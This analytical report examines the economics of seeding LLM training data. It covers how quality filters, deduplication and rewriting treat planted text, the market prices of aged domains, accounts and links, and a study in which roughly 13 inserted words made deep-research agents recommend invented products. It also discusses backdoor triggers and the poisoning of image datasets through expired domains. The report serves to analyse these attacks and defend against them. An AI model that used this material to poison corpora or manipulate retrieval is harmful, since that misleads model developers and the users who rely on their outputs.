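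Filtering seems to have the opposite effect on news. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), a classifier trained on DCLM's examples ranked news-style text at the very bottom. The paper suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat anything unlike questions and answers as low quality. That would make both real newspapers and propaganda sites posing as newspapers less likely to pass the filter.

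FineWeb-Edu selects pages from FineWeb for their educational value. A large language model rated sample pages from 0 to 5, and a much smaller model learned to imitate the ratings, because running the large one over the whole web would cost too much. Developers commonly keep pages that score at least 3.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much classifier scores depend on style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style, instructing it to keep the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar classifiers rose slightly more. Between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined.

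Some of that increase may be deserved, since a tidy page can be easier to learn from than a messy one. The researchers asked people to rate the 100 pages whose scores had changed the most, using the same criteria. The human ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of the large language model. The small classifier therefore seems to have learned to score somewhat too high from the large model's ratings, although pages picked for their large changes are not typical of the web.

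For most pages, rewriting did not change whether the filter kept them. But a seeder starting from scratch can use an encyclopedic tone with no extra effort, while honest writers of reviews and forum posts have no reason to. Over time, a filter that favors this tone could favor people who write to pass it.

A high score can also increase the dose. In the Olmo team's example, one tier appears seven times. If all of the kettle manufacturer's articles reached that tier and every repeat counted in full, 93 articles would supply the dose of 650. Repeats probably count for less than new articles, but they cost the seeder nothing.

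Better classifiers exist. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company prepared 245 billion web pages for an open-weight model. It tested classifiers on a small set of good and bad pages, hand-picked to catch their mistakes. Given one good page and one bad page, DCLM's classifier scored the good one higher 65% of the time, FineWeb-Edu's 52% and Reflection's own 91%, where guessing would give 50%. Reflection's classifier had the advantage of training on the judgments of a language model that the company had tuned for the purpose.

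Keeping the classifier private may matter as much as its accuracy. A seeder can test drafts against DCLM's public classifier until one passes, but cannot do that with Reflection's private one. Neither classifier measures truth or motive, so both would probably keep a paid review that is clear, detailed and well organized, as would a human reader who didn't know it was paid for.

### Different wording, same message

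Deduplication removes a lot of text. Exact matching alone cut Reflection's 245 billion pages to 97 billion, and a search for near copies then removed 53% of the text in its general English collection.

MinHash, the usual method for finding near copies, breaks each document into short runs of characters or words and estimates the proportion that two documents share. If the overlap is high enough, the developer keeps only one. This works well for copies of an article that differ only in their headers and footers, but poorly for paraphrases, because the runs no longer match. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains models to check factual claims, found that MinHash missed paraphrased claims in its data and added a second pass that compares meaning.

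In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted ten versions of a short passage into the training text of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Changing a few words in each version hardly reduced how well the model memorized the original. With about a third of the words changed, the model still remembered the original better than after seeing a single copy of it. They wanted to help writers detect whether developers had trained models on their work, and they measured memory for exact wording, not whether the model believed the passage.

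Models may also learn similar things from texts that share no wording. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared how different texts would change a model's parameters. They paired each of 1,000 English documents with a translation and with versions that had words dropped or letters swapped. In weak models, a document and its Chinese translation often changed the parameters in directions no more alike than those of two unrelated documents. In stronger models the directions were clearly more alike, so a translation acts more like a second copy of the document.

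Strong models may treat reworded text as repetition, but it is not obvious whether this helps seeders. Kazdan and colleagues regard repeated meaning as waste because a model trained on the same ideas over and over learns less overall, but a seeder wants that repetition. Reworded articles would then survive deduplication and still reinforce one another, much as exact copies would if they were not removed. On the other hand, *Believe It or Not* found that a far-fetched claim took hold better with many different documents than with a few repeated ones. If strong models treat rewordings as repeats, variety could lose some of that benefit. Nobody seems to have tested this directly with seeded text.

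A developer could compare meanings instead of words. For example, a small model can turn each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. Kazdan and colleagues did this for about 190 million documents. The Olmo 3 web pool, after ordinary deduplication, has about 50 times as many.

Deleting honest text may be a bigger problem than computing power. In the same study, the number of close matches grew much faster than expected once a deduplicated collection became very large. Many people write independently about the same things, so a setting strict enough to collapse 13,000 paid kettle reviews into one would probably delete many honest reviews that also discuss boiling times, limescale and broken lids. Machine-written text may be easier to catch, because the unexpected surge in close matches appeared at about a tenth of the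 size in a fully synthetic corpus.

### What the words cost

Producing 13,000 different articles would have been a serious expense until recently, but language models have nearly eliminated it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini, a small model, in July 2024 at $0.60 per million output tokens. The table is based on the assumptions that a small model still has that price, that a leading model's price is $25 per million, and, as before, that 5% of published documents reach the corpus. In the last two rows, the corpus has 15 trillion tokens.

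| Dose | Tokens to publish | Small model | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents of 1,680 tokens | 8.4 million | $5 | $210 |
| 650 kettle articles | 10.4 million | $6 | $260 |
| 0.001% of the corpus | 3 billion | $1,800 | $75,000 |
| 1% of the corpus | 3 trillion | $1.8 million | $75 million |

At these prices, writing accounts for at most about 4% of the $1 per document assumed earlier. The rest would have to cover hosting, accounts, checking the output and getting crawlers to visit. A government could afford to write 1% of a very large corpus, though seeding that much looked out of reach at $1.8 billion. It would also have to pay the other expenses, and nobody knows whether crawlers would collect three trillion tokens from one source. But deduplication no longer makes seeding as expensive as it once did, because each new version of a document costs about as much as the original,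 between a fraction of a cent and a few cents.

The Pravda network publishes cheaply and in large volume. According to DFRLab, it has used AI tools to publish millions of items. So far, it seems to be limited by how many of these items the crawler collects, and perhaps by what developers do with them afterward.

### What developers can do

Each remedy raises the seeder's costs at a different step, and most of them also remove text that developers want.

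**Separate treatment of comments.** Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could strip comments from pages before filtering, or filter them separately from the main text. If this worked perfectly, the 71.9% in the table would fall to zero. But the software would have to recognize many kinds of comment section, and the developer would lose useful discussions. User posts can be good training text, and DCLM used popular Reddit explanations as models of it. A milder option is to give less weight to pages that accept comments without an account. Neither approach would affect an article on the seeder's own site.

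Common Crawl often saves the same page several times, so a developer can compare the copies to see what has changed. New user-submitted text on an old page could be a reason for caution. This caution conflicts with common practice. The Olmo team, for example, keeps the newest version from each group of near copies, so a page with a recent seeded comment would replace the clean version from the year before. Keeping the oldest version would avoid that, but the developer would lose corrections and updates. Graf and colleagues propose these checks without testing them.

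*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed websites on lists of known disinformation sources. They also filtered Russian text more strictly, arguing that Russian law suppresses competing views on some subjects. Blocking a domain costs the developer little and can wipe out a seeder's whole investment, but someone has to identify the domain first. Stricter filtering of a whole language also catches unknown sites, but it removes independent Russian writing too, of which the model may already have too little.

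Stricter general filters can remove a lot of useful text. Reflection found that a widely used set of quality rules would have discarded 80–88% of the mathematics, science and code it had selected from the web, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. It sorted pages by subject first and used different filters for each. After deduplication, the later filters kept 57% of the text in its science and technology collection but only 14% of its general English text. A kettle review would normally be filtered as general English text.

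Zhang and colleagues recommend verifying factual claims and testing code, but this is hard to automate. They gave six language models the same instructions as their human reviewers and asked them to find the faulty documents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the humans agreed with one another at 0.92, while the models agreed with the humans at between 0.16 and 0.57.

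Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects seeded text by having GPT-4o mini rewrite each page, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

| Seeded content | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
| Trigger from a jailbreak backdoor | 6.7% |
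| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition after a trigger | 1.0% |

Rewriting is therefore a strong defense against backdoors that depend on odd strings of characters, since a seeder would need 15 to 100 times as many documents to make up for the losses. Rewriting protects much less against seeded beliefs, because a good paraphrase is supposed to preserve what the original claims. The kettle manufacturer would have to publish about 19,900 articles instead of 13,000, which would add $6,900 if each article still costs $1.

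The developer's bill is much larger. Rewriting the 4.5 trillion tokens of web text in the Olmo 3 mix would cost about $2.7 million at GPT-4o mini's launch price for output, plus the cost of processing the originals as input. A developer with its own hardware might pay less, and the same rewriting protects against every seeder at once. The developer might also have spent the money anyway, since developers usually rewrite training text to improve it. Rewriting protects the model only if the new text replaces the original, because a developer who trains on both leaves the original trigger in the corpus.

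## What do aged domains, accounts and links cost?

Text filters can't tell a paid kettle review from an honest one, so a developer may also consider the source, giving more weight to text from old domains, sites that established sites link to, or accounts with long histories. Seeders can respond with borrowed reputation, which they buy or inherit from someone else. The kettle example used an invented $5,000 for *R*, the spending on reputation. Real market prices give a sense of how much *R* can vary.

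### Why a defender would trust a long record

Criminals use up domains quickly, so a new domain is riskier than an old one. *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026), by the consultancy Interisle, covers the nearly 85 million domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com. By mid-May 2026, 10% of them were on blocklists, and Interisle estimates that criminals bought about 20%. A developer who downgraded every new domain would downgrade about four that criminals hadn't bought for each one they had. Interisle counted cybercrime, not seeding, so its figures are only a rough guide to which domains carry seeded text.

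A link from an established site suggests that somebody there thought the page was worth reading. If an account has years of ordinary posts, moderators have had years to find something wrong with it. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) explains that a new account can lose access over weak signs of abuse, but platforms want much stronger evidence before they disable an old one, to avoid hurting real users.

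All of these records belong to a web address or a username, and the person who controls it can sell it.

### Domains

Domains are leased, and if the holder stops paying, most registries allow some time to recover the domain before deleting it and letting anyone register it again. Specialist services try to register valuable names as soon as they become available, and hold an auction if several customers want the same one. Some registrars auction expiring domains before the registry deletes them.

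Infoblox, a network-security company, counted about 65,000 domain re-registrations a day in the first half of 2026. They made up nearly 20% of new registrations under generic top-level domains, and nearly 30% under .net and .xyz.

The best evidence on prices comes from a criminal operation. Infoblox's *7 million in expired domains fuel a streaming empire* (August 2026) describes a group, which the company calls Sable Squirrel, that runs pirate sports streams, gambling sites and malware on more than 10,000 domains. Infoblox estimates that the group has spent more than $7 million on expired domains, including the former sites of a French football club, a Brazilian community bank and a long-running policy blog.

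The average is $700 a domain ($7 million across 10,000 domains), but it includes cheap new domains as well as expired ones. Infoblox could price about 160 of the expired domains individually, and they cost more than $430,000 in total, or roughly $2,700 each. At that price, $7 million would buy about 2,600 domains.

Sable Squirrel bought domains for their visitors, links and clean record with security software, and it earns the money back from gambling. Nobody appears to have measured whether buying a domain helps get text into a training corpus. The Olmo 3 steps described earlier include a blocklist but don't favor old domains, so in a similar pipeline a good record would help mainly by keeping the domain off the blocklist or attracting the crawler.

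Image datasets once offered a much cheaper route. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied datasets that list the web addresses of images, usually with captions, but do not contain the images. Anyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the images, perhaps years after somebody compiled the list. If a domain on the list has expired, whoever buys it can supply different images to everyone who downloads from it afterwards.

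The team checked for expired domains in 2022 and priced them in 2023. For $60 a year, a buyer could control at least 0.01% of the images in several datasets. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images, or nearly 700 per dollar. When the team replaced only 1,000 images in its own copy of the dataset, the trained model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used this route. Dataset publishers can guard against it by publishing a hash of each original file, a short code computed from its contents, so that downloaders can reject any file that has changed. Six of the datasets now include hashes. The check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resized images. In a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

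A seeder who buys an aged domain cannot change text that has already been archived. Common Crawl stores the text of each page along with its address, so buying a kettle blog in 2026 does not alter the copy saved in 2024. The new owner has to publish new pages, wait for the crawler to collect them and pass the same filters as any other site.

Attackers can still change text just before somebody saves a copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a snapshot of English Wikipedia could have captured such edits in 6.5% of its articles before volunteers reverted them. They suggested holding each snapshot for review. By their figures, volunteers revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

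### Accounts

Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent to a phone number. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards will receive that code for a fee. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these fees for more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko et al., *Science*, 2025) analyzes a year of its data.

Verification prices vary widely by country. In the year to July 2025, the average was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Japan and Australia have more expensive SIM cards and require photo identification.

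When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider succeeded 21% of the time and another more than 90%, largely because platforms can recognize many virtual phone numbers. If both charged the average US price, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first provider and at most $0.29 from the second.

A verified account is new and has no posts or followers, so a defender who weights text by account history would give it little credit. An established account costs far more, as the table shows. The first column gives the Cambridge averages. The second covers ready-made fake accounts and comes from *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report for NATO's strategic communications center. The third gives median asking prices from *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and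 colleagues, 2024), which found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces.

| Platform | Phone verification | Ready-made fake account | Established account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $0.08 (listed as Meta) | €0.086 | $14 |
| X | $0.10 | €0.013 | $17 |
| Instagram | $0.10 | €0.008 | $298 |
| TikTok | $0.11 | €0.072 | $755 |
| YouTube | not given | €0.067 | $759 |

On some platforms, a ready-made fake account costs less than the average verification price in the Cambridge figures, probably because bulk sellers can use phone numbers from the cheapest countries.

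The cheapest accounts may not last. Five weeks after Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake likes and comments, X had removed 82% of the accounts that delivered them, while TikTok had removed only 4%. If the accounts in the table were removed at the same rates, each account that lasted five weeks would cost about €0.07 on either platform, counting the money spent on the ones removed, even though the list price is more than five times as high on TikTok.

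The prices of established accounts do not measure the value of age alone, because sellers also charge for followers, which an account does not need in order to get text into a corpus. Many of the accounts are also not very old. Beluri and colleagues found creation dates for some of them, and more than 70% of those accounts were less than three and a half years old.

Older evidence suggests that age alone was once cheap to buy. Thomas and colleagues bought about 120,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers in 2012 and 2013, at a median price of $0.04 and never more than $0.20. The accounts averaged about 30 days old, and some sellers routinely offered accounts more than a year old (Krebs on Security, 2013). Thomas and colleagues found little connection between an account's age and how long it survived after purchase.

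An aged Reddit account might be worth more for seeding training data than an aged Instagram account, because some developers use popular Reddit posts as examples of good text. DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* lists sites that advertise aged Reddit accounts, but research on the accounts' prices is lacking.

### Links

The prices of links come from the marketing industry. BuzzStream sells software for winning press coverage, so it has an interest in making bought links look like a bad deal, but its data is extensive. BuzzStream's *The Cost of Guest Posts, Based on 500k Sites* (2026) analyzes 257,267 websites that sell guest posts, which are articles that an outsider pays a site to publish with a link to the outsider's own site. BuzzStream's *Link Building Pricing and Costs* (2026) gives prices for other kinds of link as of October 20, 2026.

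| Link | Average price |
|---|---|
| Added to an existing article | $179 |
| In a guest post, bought from the site | $295 |
| In a guest post, bought through a vendor | $461 |
| Earned through a publicity campaign | $1,250–1,500 |
| In a guest post on a high-quality site, through a vendor | $3,130 |
| In a guest post on a top-tier site, through a vendor | $6,018 |
| In a guest post on a top-tier news site, through a vendor | $7,209 |

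BuzzStream judges a site's quality by its search traffic and its Domain Rating, a score out of 100 based on the links to the site. A high-quality site needs a rating of 71 to 80 and at least 50,000 visits a month, and a top-tier site needs at least 81 and 100,000. Only 1.37% of the sites met either standard, and 96.2% counted as low quality. About 40% had no search traffic.

A defender who only counted links would be easy to fool, because inserting a link on a site rated below 10 costs $113. Weighting each link by the standing of its source site would push seeders toward the few expensive sites. But these ratings measure popularity, and a popular site can still sell space to anyone.

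### Buying, earning or waiting

The cheapest way to get an old domain is to register one and wait. At an assumed $12 a year, ten domains held for five years cost $600, compared with $27,000 for ten expired ones at Sable Squirrel's average. But the newly registered domains would have no links unless somebody gave them content worth linking to, and the seeder would have to plan five years ahead. Buying on a market removes the need to plan ahead. The Twitter sellers stockpiled accounts months before they sold them, so buyers could get aged accounts without waiting.

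The cost of earning links through useful content varies widely. BuzzStream puts a typical publicity campaign at $5,000 to $10,000 for links from six or seven sites. It also describes a page of ChatGPT statistics that attracted links from more than 1,000 sites over time. Such content costs about $5,000 to $10,000 to produce, or at most about $10 a link. The page is a hand-picked success, and most pages attract far fewer links. Earning links this way also requires making something readers want, which buying links does not.

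Suppose the kettle manufacturer spreads its 13,000 articles across ten sites to limit the damage if one is blocklisted. Publishing still costs $13,000, and 5% of the articles reach the corpus if the sites meet the developer's standard. The last column is the total cost divided by the 2.3 percentage points left after post-training in the original kettle example.

| What the developer checks | What the manufacturer buys | Reputation | Total | Cost per point |
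|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Ten new domains at $12 | $120 | $13,120 | $5,700 |
| Text and domain history | Ten expired domains at $2,700 | $27,000 | $40,000 | $17,400 |
| Text, history and strong links | The same domains, plus five high-quality guest-post links for each at $3,130 | $183,500 | $196,500 | $85,400 |

Checking domain history triples the manufacturer's costs, and checking both domain history and links multiplies them by 15. Earning the 50 links at $1,500 each would lower the total with both checks to $115,000, but journalists would then have to take an interest in ten separate kettle sites.

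Scrutiny also makes it more expensive to spread the risk. At the strictest level, each extra site costs $18,350 before it publishes anything.

These costs would deter a small company more than a government. The $183,500 is about 0.4% of the $46.5 million that Israel agreed to pay Clock Tower X. The cost is also fixed, so it adds $14 per article for 13,000 articles but only $0.18 per article for a million. A developer could make the cost grow with volume by limiting how much text it takes from any one domain. That would also cut text from large, legitimate sites unless the developer exempted them.

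### Which prices rise with demand?

A signal gets more expensive only if sellers can't easily produce more of it. Phone verifications are easy to produce, and Thomas and colleagues found them offered for $0.10 to $0.25 in 2013. The Cambridge averages for most large social networks are now around $0.10.

The Cambridge team found that prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections. These apps show a user's phone number, so a campaign needs numbers from the country it is targeting. The team found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can pass unnoticed in another. Demand therefore seems to raise prices when buyers need something local, but only modestly.

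Enforcement can raise the cost of a working account without much change in the list price. With the researchers' help, Twitter disabled 95% of the accounts that the 27 sellers had registered, including those not yet sold. Prices barely moved, but 90% of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterward were already suspended when they were delivered. At the median price of $0.04, a working account would therefore have cost $0.40.

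Good domains and strong links are scarcer. Each expired domain has its own history and goes to the highest bidder at auction. Infoblox lost one of its own domains after missing the renewal notices. The new owner first asked $40,000 for it and now asks more than $52,000. BuzzStream's data includes only about 3,500 high-quality and top-tier sites that sell guest posts.

BuzzStream expects link prices to rise in 2027. A public-relations executive it interviewed thinks top sites already charge more because language models use them as a signal of a brand's credibility. Comparing BuzzStream's new survey with the previous year's can't measure inflation, because the new one covers nearly ten times as many sites. The average price of a top-tier guest post was about $965 in the earlier survey and $6,018 in the new one.

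Higher prices would also attract new sellers. If developers announced that they trusted ten-year-old blogs, people who had never thought of selling their blogs would start to receive offers. Old blogs would cost more, but a larger share of them would have new owners, so a blog's age would be a less reliable sign that developers could trust it.

### Resetting reputation after a sale

A defender can limit this trade by resetting a domain's reputation when it changes owners. This is easiest when the registry has deleted the domain, because re-registering it gives it a new creation date. A developer that has a record of earlier domains can then recognize the name and treat it as a new domain.

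Domains that change hands before deletion, including those sold in registrars' early auctions, usually keep their original creation date. Many country-code registries don't publish creation dates at all. A developer can look for a change of registrar or hosting instead, but honest owners do this too, and privacy services often hide the owner's name. Infoblox often couldn't determine from the records who was using re-registered domains or for what purpose.

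The archive itself may be a better source, because its saved copies show when a football club's site has turned into a betting site between one crawl and the next. A developer could keep the site's old weight for pages saved before the change and restart it from zero for pages saved afterward. This would preserve the club's match reports without giving the new owner any of the weight the site had earned.

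Any automatic reset will make mistakes. Carlini and colleagues searched one image dataset for domains with new owners and altered pictures. An exact comparison of files flagged two domains that still belonged to their original owners, because the registrations had lapsed and the sites had re-encoded their images. A temporary loss of weight would harm such owners less than a permanent block.

A waiting period would also hurt buyers like Sable Squirrel, which took two weeks or less to start using 94% of the expired domains that Infoblox could trace. A six-month wait would tie up the buyer's money and give blocklist maintainers time to add the domains. The developer would lose some recent text from honest new owners.

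For accounts, the platform is in the best position to act. YouTube gives each channel a permanent identifier that stays the same when the name, description and videos change. *Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) used this identifier to follow channels after their owners had put them up for sale. It counted a channel as repurposed if the new name had no visible connection to the old one and the description contained no trace of the channel's former identity. Most repurposed channels were not suspended, and they generally kept gaining subscribers. In a separate sample of about 1.4 million channels, roughly 0.25% changed identity in this way within three months.

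YouTube could reset a channel's standing after a name change, or at least show its former names. Miguel and Grégoire, of the research group EU DisinfoLab, recommend more openness about name changes. A crawler that saves only the visible page may record only the current name, so a developer would depend on the platform to publish the earlier ones.

Resets of this kind depend on detecting a change of identity, which a careful buyer can avoid. If the kettle manufacturer bought a respected kettle blog before its domain registration expired and kept the name, subject and writers, neither the creation date nor the archived pages would reveal the sale.

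## What does a seeder gain by publishing on trusted platforms?

A seeder can benefit from a respected site's reputation without owning the site. Anyone can open a Reddit account, edit Wikipedia, upload code to GitHub or start a blog on Medium. Press-release wires and many news sites sell space to outsiders. Publishing this way costs little or nothing, whereas ten aged domains with strong links would cost the kettle manufacturer $183,500.

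Google's official policy in web search is to generally presume that a new page is about as good as the rest of its domain. The Olmo team gives no such credit, but a seeder still benefits in a pipeline like theirs because crawlers already visit the host, and a developer can't block the host without losing everything else there. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that AI companies will tolerate some poisoning on Reddit because they need text written by people. That is an outsider's opinion, but it fits the DCLM team's choice of popular Reddit posts as examples of good text.

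### What the hosts charge and what they remove

The table compares six kinds of host. The price for news sites is an estimate by the marketer Scott Moses, reported in *Explaining site reputation abuse* (Rijo, 2026).

| Host | Cost of entry | Who can remove the text | Route into training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Free | Volunteer moderators, staff, automated systems | Web crawls; licenses to Google and OpenAI agreed in 2024 |
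| Wikipedia | Free | Volunteer editors | Web crawls and Wikipedia's own snapshots |
| GitHub | Free | The project's owner, GitHub's staff | Collections of public code |
| Medium | Free | Medium's staff | Web crawls |
| Press-release wire | A fee per release | The wire, which earns the fee | Web crawls, often of many copies |
| News site's paid section | $600 to more than $2,000 per placement | The publisher, which earns the fee | Web crawls |

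Paid placements are a poor way to deliver a large dose. Even if every one reached the corpus, 650 of them would cost the kettle manufacturer between $390,000 and $1.3 million. It could deliver the same dose through ten sites of its own, with aged domains and strong links, for $196,500. A press release wire is still useful because it spreads one text over many sites, which may be why a Meta model could reproduce a Chinese broadcaster's press release.

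The main drawback of the free hosts is the risk of removal. Reddit counted 2.2 billion new posts and comments in the second half of 2025, and moderators, staff or the authors themselves removed about 154 million of them, or 7%. Spam accounted for 54% of the removals by staff. In July 2026, Reddit said its updated detection systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views*). At the 2025 rate of posting, that is about 0.2% of what users write each day.

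These figures count only the spam that Reddit caught, and nobody knows how much it missed, so they don't give a seeder's odds of success. They also don't show whether Reddit removed a post before or after a crawler copied it. Comparable figures for GitHub, Medium and the wires are lacking.

Wikipedia's volunteers revert most bad edits within a day, but some last much longer. One editor of the Chinese edition wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history over more than a decade before being exposed in 2022. These "Zhemao hoaxes" survived because they looked like the work of a diligent contributor.

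A seeder could also reach training data without using well-known platforms. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3, while Common Crawl supplies 97%. Graf and colleagues point out that, at their estimated inclusion rate of 0.13%, comments could reach about twice as many documents as Wikipedia supplies. Those comments would be spread over thousands of small sites, many of them unmonitored.

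### Thirteen words in a search result

The best measurements of the standing a post inherits from its platform come from web search. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech studied AI systems that answer a question by running many searches and writing a report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as dating apps and antivirus software, to three open systems called Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink.

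Sites that publish users' own posts supplied 17–23% of the pages these systems retrieved, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit. The systems repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set comparing products. A seeder could therefore alter one popular page and reach many users without knowing what they will ask.

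To test this, the researchers picked the user-written page that each system retrieved most often for each topic. They intercepted the search results before the system received them and added about 13 words recommending an invented product, service or business. They posted nothing on the live web. A search result normally includes about 25 words from the page, so the addition made up roughly a third of the text the system received from that page.

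| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Report named the invented entity | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Report named it, counting only runs that returned the page | 51% | 49% | 38% |

The second row is closer to what a seeder would get than the last row, which the paper's summary features. Success also varied by topic. When the altered page came up, the systems named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. On supplements, few user-written pages came up repeatedly, so there was almost nothing to alter. A separate test used a more varied set of 460 questions adapted from Reddit's supplement communities, and 10% of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

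The inserted text still had an effect on longer pages, where it was a smaller share of the content. The team added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, on three pages per topic. The added words made up at most 4% of all the text retrieved, but the invented entity still appeared in 18–31% of the systems' reports.

These rates assume the comment is still there when the search engine retrieves it. The team did not test whether moderators would remove it first. The three systems also used GPT-4o mini, and a stronger model might be harder to manipulate. For commercial products, the team could only count citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent, so exposure to this kind of manipulation may differ greatly between companies.

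The study measures retrieval, not how much a model would learn from the same words in training. A popular thread is valuable to a seeder in search because thousands of answers can draw on it. But deduplication leaves roughly one copy of that thread in a training corpus, however popular it is. A 13-word comment is about 17 tokens, so the kettle manufacturer would need some 30,000 such comments in the corpus to match the amount of text in its 650 articles.

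One result does apply to training data, from which developers often remove high-perplexity text because unpredictable text tends to be garbled. In the Cornell study, three detectors of this general kind scored between 0.62 and 0.68 at distinguishing search results with the added words from those without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The altered text was slightly more predictable than what real users had written, so a filter of this kind would remove genuine comments first.

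The team also tested Co-STORM with eight large user-content platforms blocked. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and an automated quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The paper concludes that blocking these sites degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 is weak support for that. The researchers argue that their measures barely capture the loss of first-hand experience, which is plausible but leaves the actual harm to the reports unknown.

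### Google's attempt to separate pages from hosts

Google has spent more than two years trying to stop outsiders from using a website's reputation, a practice that marketers call parasite SEO (search engine optimization) and Google calls site reputation abuse. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday-loan company that pays a respected website to carry its pages, and searchers think they are dealing with that website.

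In March 2024, Google announced a rule against sites publishing outside material mainly to exploit their own search rankings. Rijo reports that coupon sections run by CNN, USA Today, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times stopped ranking when enforcement began in May. The rule allows other outside material and exempts forums, comment sections and press-release services.

Google's reviewers judge a section of a site by looking for signs of editorial control. They check whether it matches the rest of the site in design and quality, whether anyone takes responsibility for it, and whether near-identical text appears elsewhere. An unsigned article about CBD oil would probably fail if a business publication copied it from a marketplace and didn't link to it from any menu. A freelancer's original cooking articles would probably pass, even with shopping links, if they clearly named the freelancer and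 the responsible editor. A kettle manufacturer could probably pass too, by paying for an original, signed review that fits the site.

Publishers objected that the rule penalized them for a normal source of income. In April 2025, four European press associations complained in ENPA's *Joint letters* that Google was demoting sites for working with outside companies, regardless of the material's quality or how closely editors supervised it. They reported sharp losses of traffic in at least five countries. News Media Europe argued in *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) that the rule existed to protect Google's own ranking systems.

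The European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025 after finding "indications" that Google was demoting news sites that carried promotional material (Jones, 2025, *Brussels to probe Google for allegedly demoting news in search results*). The case fell under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Google called the investigation misguided and pointed out that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim.

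Google then relented in Europe. Under its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), penalties imposed by reviewers stopped affecting searches in the European Economic Area on August 30. There, Google may instead treat the offending section as separate from its host, so that it eventually ranks on its own merits. The penalties still apply elsewhere. A Commission spokesman welcomed what he called the "repeal" of the policy and said the Commission would monitor its replacement, according to Outlook Business' *Google tweaks search spam rules in Europe after EU antitrust probe*.

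The European version suits a developer better than the penalty does. A developer that gives extra weight to trusted sites could withhold it from a paid section and score that section's pages like those of an unknown site. Useful articles would still enter the training corpus. Publishers would also have less reason to complain, since a lower weight in the corpus doesn't reduce their traffic.

Reviewing sites may be affordable because one decision can cover a whole section of a site. If a reviewer spent an hour on each of the roughly 3,500 better sites in BuzzStream's data, at an assumed $50 an hour, reviewing them all once would cost $175,000, slightly less than the kettle manufacturer would spend on reputation for ten sites. But reviewers would have to repeat the work as sites changed, and many sites mix guest posts with their own articles, so the guest posts have no section of their own.

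### One message on many platforms

A seeder can also reduce the risk of losing every copy of a message by spreading it over several hosts. Suppose the kettle manufacturer posts 1,000 articles, and each host has a one-in-five chance of finding and deleting all the articles posted there before a crawl. If all the articles are on one host, the manufacturer has a one-in-five chance of losing them all. If it puts 200 on each of five hosts, and the hosts act independently, that chance falls to 1 in 3,125. The expected dose is 800 surviving articles either way.

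The chance that at least one host discovers the campaign rises from 20% to 67%. One host's discovery may also lead to others, because once it publishes what it found, the other hosts can search for the same product claims, links and usernames.

Spreading pages across sites also makes one seeder look like several people who agree, which helps with systems that consult several sources. When the Cornell team altered three pages per topic instead of one, the share of reports naming the invented entity rose to 41% for Co-STORM, 46% for STORM and 33% for OmniThink. These shares were only 1.2 to 1.5 times those with one altered page, and most of the increase came from the altered text coming up more often. Nobody appears to have tested whether training on 1,000 articles from five hosts changes a model more than training on 1,000 equally varied articles from one.

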